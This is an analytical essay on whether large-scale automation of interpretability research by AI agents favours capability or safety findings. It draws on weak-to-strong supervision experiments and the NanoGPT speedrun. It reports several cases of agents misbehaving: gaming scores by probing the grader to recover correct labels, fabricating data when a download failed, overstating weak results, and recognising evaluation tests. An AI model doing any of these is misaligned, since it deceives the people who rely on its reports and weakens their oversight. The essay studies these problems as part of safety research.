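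Still, agents have done much better on some problems where they can measure progress automatically and try many variations, as Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher did. Amplifying an attention head is this kind of problem, because an agent can try a strength, count the correct answers and try again. Mechanist raised the scores but did not settle whether the head really represents belief, which an agent can't determine by the same trial and error.

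## How large-scale automation changes the balance

If agents run a hundred times as many interpretability experiments as people do now, they should produce about a hundred times as many findings of both kinds, those that help safety and those that help capability. The ratio stays the same unless something affects one kind more than the other. Safety findings may be harder to check. Rare findings with very large effects become more likely as the number of experiments grows. Agents that can make a discovery and test it in training may shorten the time before developers use it. Agents that search directly for better training methods may find the same capability gains without using interpretability.

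### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose researchers produce N interpretability findings a year. If the findings hold up, 5 percent of them would help make models more capable and 10 percent would help make them safer. Developers use a finding only after someone has checked it. Automatic tests can check 10,000 capability findings a year, while people can check 200 safety findings. The number of usable findings each year is then

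capability = min(0.05 × N, 10,000)

safety = min(0.10 × N, 200)

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose also that one finding in 10,000 leads to a very large capability gain and one in 10,000 to a very large safety gain, and that a large gain looks like any other useful finding until someone checks it.

| | Before automation | 100 times the volume, unlimited checking | 100 times the volume, same checking | 100 times the volume, 10 times the safety checking |
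|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Usable for capability | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Usable for safety | 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Safety findings per capability finding | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a large capability gain in a year | 10% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Chance of a large safety gain in a year | 10% | Over 99% | 18% | 86% |

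If people can still check only 200 safety findings a year, automation doubles the number of usable safety findings and multiplies the number of usable capability findings by a hundred. To keep the ratio between the two at 2, people would have to check 10,000 safety findings a year, fifty times their capacity.

Nobody knows the real shares. The model assumes that every ordinary finding is equally valuable and that reviewers pick safety findings at random. If reviewers could recognise the most promising 200 out of 10,000, they would lose much less.

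### Why speed is easier to check than honesty

An agent can check its own claim to have found a better way to train a model. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, agents tried to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent trained the model eight times from fixed random starting points. A program accepted the record only if the average loss was below 3.27859, a margin that a recipe would reach by luck about once in a thousand attempts.

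Agents have improved quickly on tasks like this. According to *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

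No program can check a model's honesty in the same way, because a model that passes every test may just be recognising the tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. People have to judge whether the tests were good enough and whether the evidence from the model's internals means what it seems to mean, which takes time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two research projects done by agents because each one took experts on its exact question days to grade.

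This difference also affects what people choose to work on. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a 2025 online essay, describes liking capability work because "the system immediately tells you when your next idea sucks". A reader replied that alignment is hard largely because it lacks this feedback, as researchers don't know of a number that is safe to push up.

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of using agents for interpretability experiments. A programming agent can run a test suite and keep going until everything passes, but in research "there is no such verifiable reward", so agents often can't tell whether a result is right or when to stop. Goodfire's agents tended to be optimistic. Some made up data when they couldn't download the real dataset, called a weak score "meaningful signal", or accepted 100 percent accuracy that came from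 a bug. Goodfire considers human verification the main bottleneck to running more experiments. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) similarly concluded that the difficulty for the field as a whole had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produce.

AI can do part of the reviewing. Goodfire uses critic agents that look for errors in finished experiments, and in one case GPT-5 caught a mistake in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Tan's system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether the experiments give the same results when run again, and whether the findings extend to new cases. These checks catch bugs and flukes, but they are less useful against a mistaken idea of how a model represents honesty, because every rerun would repeat the same mistake.

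Leaving a result unchecked also does little harm. Goodfire points out that people find it hard to work on a program when they don't understand the code that agents added, but they can ignore an unreviewed experiment. In the illustration, the 9,800 unchecked safety findings are a wasted opportunity, but they don't slow down work on the other 200.

The asymmetry depends on how much capability work and how much safety work can be scored reliably, so it isn't strictly a divide between the two. Some safety claims are easy to check, such as whether a probe detects a backdoor that researchers planted, and some capability claims are hard to check, such as whether a model has better judgement about research. Proxy tasks such as Google DeepMind's would raise the share of safety work that can be scored reliably.

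### A safety problem with a score

Agents can do very well on a safety problem when it has a score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described how agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had worked on a problem that people may face when they supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the experiment, a model with half a billion parameters plays the supervisor. It labels which of two chatbot answers is better, making many mistakes, and researchers use its labels to train a student model with 4 billion parameters. The score is

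(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

where each term is a model's accuracy on new examples. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no lasting damage.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents, which shared findings and code with one another, reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model time, or about $22 per agent-hour.

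The methods didn't always work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to maths and programming, changing only their settings. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on maths, because it relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code. The researchers also trained Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system, using a method with a score of 0.78. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they drew out the larger model's knowledge badly by asking it only for a one-letter choice.

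The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. In maths, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. In programming, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Some of the shortcuts also passed tests on harder or unfamiliar questions, which are a standard way to catch them.

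A score saved people from running the experiments, but they still had to make sure that a high score meant what they intended. Wen and colleagues expect designing good evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. If they are right, the safety field's capacity to check findings will depend less on how many findings people can read and more on how many trustworthy scores people can devise.

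Some of the agents' methods used interpretability. In one, which scored 0.93, the agents built a probe without any labels by looking for a direction in the student's activations whose output reverses when the two chatbot answers swap places, as a real judgement of quality should. They then trained the student more often on examples where the probe's output matched the weak teacher's label. Another method, which scored 0.75, favoured examples whose label matched those of other examples with similar activations.

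In these cases, agents working on a problem from safety research used a model's internals to train it better. Anyone with plenty of data but few good labels could use the same methods to save money, so a success on this problem is hard to assign to one side of the ratio.

### Giving interpretability a score

Agents might make similar progress in interpretability if someone could score their work. The 2025 essay *Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes a way to do this. One agent studies a model and writes a description of its internals. A second agent uses the description to predict the model's behaviour on tasks the first agent has never seen. The first agent earns a reward if its description makes the predictions more accurate or less resource-intensive than they would be if the second agent could only test the model. Because the tasks are new, the first agent can't succeed with a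 trick that works on only one of them.

The tasks need answers that are expensive to predict from behaviour but cheap to verify. The essay's author thinks about 25 would be enough and gives several examples:

- Predict which of a set of training examples would lower the loss most.
- Find the first token at which a model is over 90 percent confident of its final answer.
- Estimate how well a model would do with the best possible prompt.

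The first would help developers choose training data, and the second would let a model stop early and save compute. The third is useful to safety evaluators and to anyone selling the model. The author accepts that the tasks need not relate to safety, because the aim is a general method that researchers can later apply to safety problems. But an agent trained this way would spend much of its time producing findings that developers can use immediately. The safety benefit would come later and depend on whether the method also works on safety problems.

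The author expects the approach to carry over to some problems, such as telling whether a model failed a test on purpose, but doubts that it would help detect a model that is scheming towards a goal much longer-term than anything in the tasks. The approach also doesn't cover questions such as what it means for an AI system to accept correction, because researchers would first have to work out what to measure. Having another language model judge the results doesn't solve this, since agents would learn to exploit the judge's biases.

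The essay forecasts, with 66 percent confidence, that AI will be able to automate open-ended interpretability research between 2027 and 2030. It assumes that this requires models that can finish tasks that take a person 40 to 1,000 hours. Anthropic reports that the length of task models can reliably complete has recently doubled about every four months, and that Claude Mythos Preview could manage at least 16 hours in spring 2026. If that pace continued, models would reach 40 hours in autumn 2026 and 1,000 hours in spring 2028. These dates are extrapolations, and the 16-hour measurement behind them comes mostly from tasks with a clear definition of success. The papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents are less capable at open-ended research.

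### More chances of a large gain

In the illustration, automation doesn't change the odds that any one finding leads to a large capability gain. But with 1,000 findings a year, researchers would wait ten years on average for such a gain, and with 100,000 they would expect ten a year. At the lower volume, there is a 61 percent chance that five years pass without one. The lack of major advances that the sceptics pointed to in 2023 is therefore consistent with odds per finding that would be dangerous at a hundred times the volume.

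Large safety gains also become more likely, provided that someone notices them. An agent that finds a much faster way to train a model will see the improvement in the loss, but a reliable sign of deception will be one promising probe among thousands, and the agent that finds it may need to convince a person that it is different from the rest.

But a hundred times as many experiments may not produce a hundred times as many ideas. When Wen and colleagues let nine agents choose their own directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions. Giving each agent a different starting direction kept their approaches more varied and led to higher scores. Prime Intellect tested 18 models in 153 runs, and nearly all the models found the same winning ideas. If only one in twenty of the 100,000 findings in the illustration were distinct, the chance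 of a large capability gain in a year would fall from near certainty to 39 percent, which is still four times the chance before automation.

### From finding to use

One person with a small model can already move quickly from an observation about its internals to a better training recipe. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss in the least time. By 2025, a full training run took under three minutes on eight GPUs. One contributor, who doesn't work in AI and wrote an essay on that year's records, noticed that the model perfectly predicted the web address of a food blog the second time it appeared in a text. Working out how the last layer did this led them to let some layers look further back in the text after training, which improved the record.

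Agents can both find a mechanism and use it, as Mechanist did when it found belief heads and then amplified them. No engineer then has to come across a paper, believe it and find time to try it.

If large-scale automation cut the usual delay between a capability finding and its use from twelve months to two, each such gain would arrive ten months sooner. If safety findings still took as long as before, the margin of safety before dangerous AI arrives would shrink by up to ten months. This would be a one-time loss unless the earlier gains also made the agents better at research. If safety findings sped up by the same ten months, the margin wouldn't change.

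For the largest models, the delay could even favour safety. Developers can add a monitor to a model they already have, while a new architecture or optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights) has to wait for the next big training run and may not work at that scale. Some ideas from small models do work on much larger ones. The optimizer Muon came out of the speedrun, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese models. Other ideas don't, as the failed test on Claude Sonnet 4 shows. But someone also has to decide that a monitor can be trusted, so slow checking could cancel out this advantage.

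### Searching for better training directly

The strongest reason to worry less is that agents may not need interpretability to make models more capable. The speedrun is a good source of evidence because its contributors explain each change and anyone can measure the result. The 2025 essay covers 16 changes and roughly estimates how much time each saved. Three of them are closely connected to findings about a model's internals.

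| Change to the model | Finding behind it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Add a little of the previous token's vector to each token | Several attention heads often do nothing but attend to the previous token | 1.5 seconds |
| Give each attention head a gate | Heads otherwise have no way to do nothing and attend to the first token | 0.5 seconds |
| Remove the first feed-forward block | Ablation showed that it mattered least | 1.5 seconds |
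| All 16 changes | | 28 seconds |

Together the three account for about an eighth of the estimated savings. The changes to how far back each layer looks saved another 4 seconds, and they also drew partly on observing what the model attended to. So looking inside the model helped, but most of the gains came from ordinary work on data, arithmetic and software. An AI system from the company Hiverge contributed three of the other changes, which together saved about 2 seconds.

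METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 speedrun records set between May 2024 and March 2026 by where their ideas came from. In that time, 36 contributors cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, adapted techniques a further 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the speedrun a further 1.6-fold. Fairly simple changes produced most of the speedup.

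Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent fused several operations into a single faster program, another improved how the GPU reads memory, and a third worked on communication between GPUs and on the connections that skip layers. The fourth adjusted the learning rate, trained on shorter texts first, and discovered that the software had been ignoring one setting for months. METR judged all four contributions useful but not deep, and noted that recent human records looked similar.

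Agents have since run far larger searches. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested only whether agents could reproduce improvements people had already made. By May 2026, agents were setting records. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using 14,000 GPU-hours. This version of the speedrun counts training steps instead of time. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. People stepped in about 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were doing.

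By August the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect then started agents, without internet access, from a recipe that took 3,290 steps. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap to the human record. The next best, Claude Opus 5, closed 54 percent. The stronger models stood out more for careful testing than for their ideas. They repeated borderline experiments, returned to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed parts that no longer helped.

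Prime Intellect doesn't describe any of these agents studying heads, neurons or features. Some agents tried to understand the optimizer through small simulations, with mixed results. Kimi K3 worked out a mathematically cleaner version of one of the optimizer's steps, but in a real training run the loss was slightly higher, at 3.289 instead of 3.287.

This is only limited evidence that agents don't need interpretability. The rules fixed the model's architecture and data, so an agent couldn't have used a finding about attention heads to add a gate or a smearing step. A fair test would give two teams of agents the same compute and the freedom to change the architecture, but give only one team interpretability tools.

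If direct search finds most of the same gains, interpretability's counterfactual contribution to capability falls. In the illustration, all 5,000 capability findings were attributed to interpretability. If agents searching directly would have made 98 percent of those gains just as soon, interpretability adds only 100, and with 200 usable safety findings the ratio of safety to capability findings rises from 0.04 to 2. At 90 percent, the ratio would be 0.4.

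That would be a reason to continue interpretability research, because giving it up would do almost nothing to slow capability. But it wouldn't make AI development safer overall, since capability would still advance by the full 5,000 findings while safety advanced by 200.

Direct search may also lack new ideas. When Prime Intellect required its agents to propose new methods, they failed to improve on the baseline, and the record-setting runs depended on ideas that people kept publishing. In August, no run produced a fundamentally new method, though Prime Intellect can't say whether this reflects the models or the setup. If agents are good at testing and combining ideas but poor at inventing them, they would benefit from a supply of new ones, which interpretability could provide. Direct search would then make interpretability findings more valuable for capability.

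People disagree about whether interpretability or methods that ignore a model's internals will prove stronger. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* gives one person's guesses from 2025: a 15 percent chance that methods that ignore internals will beat interpretability on every task of the kind the paper proposes, and a 40 percent chance that automated interpretability will explain most or all of what a network does.

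### How much interpretability agents already do

AI companies have disclosed little about how many interpretability experiments agents run. The clearest figures are for capability work, such as Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that agents set up by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, ran 700 experiments in two days. For safety research, Anthropic's weak-to-strong project provides a firm figure of 800 agent-hours, but only some of that work used the model's internals.

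Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. These numbers cover all kinds of research and engineering, not only interpretability. Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how they divide up their computing power, but none of these measures counts interpretability experiments.

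Goodfire has said more about how it uses AI agents than about how many experiments they run. All of its researchers and engineers use AI tools every day, and its agents can run experiments without supervision. In one trial, an agent found a direction in an image model's weights that could be used to change the model's performance by guiding pruning and reducing unwanted memorisation. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in a single night. The job takes six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each. Data for very large studies is therefore available, but these figures measure data collection rather than the number of experiments agents run.

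Larger claims are still plans or predictions. Cammarata wants researchers to test explanations of neurons "at agentic scale", and Goodfire expects that developers will soon be able to get predictably more interpretability by spending more on computing. Agents already run thousands of experiments when they have a score to improve, so a hundredfold increase is possible, but no company has reported such an increase in interpretability.

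The successes that companies do report may also give too favourable a picture. In a July note on measuring AI's contribution to research, METR (2026) warns that reports of agents improving on hard optimisation problems are biased towards successes, and that the gains are difficult to compare with the human effort they would have taken. The same bias probably affects interpretability, where failed explanations are even less likely to be published. To estimate the ratio, outsiders would need to know how many experiments agents ran, how many of the results people checked, and how many held up.
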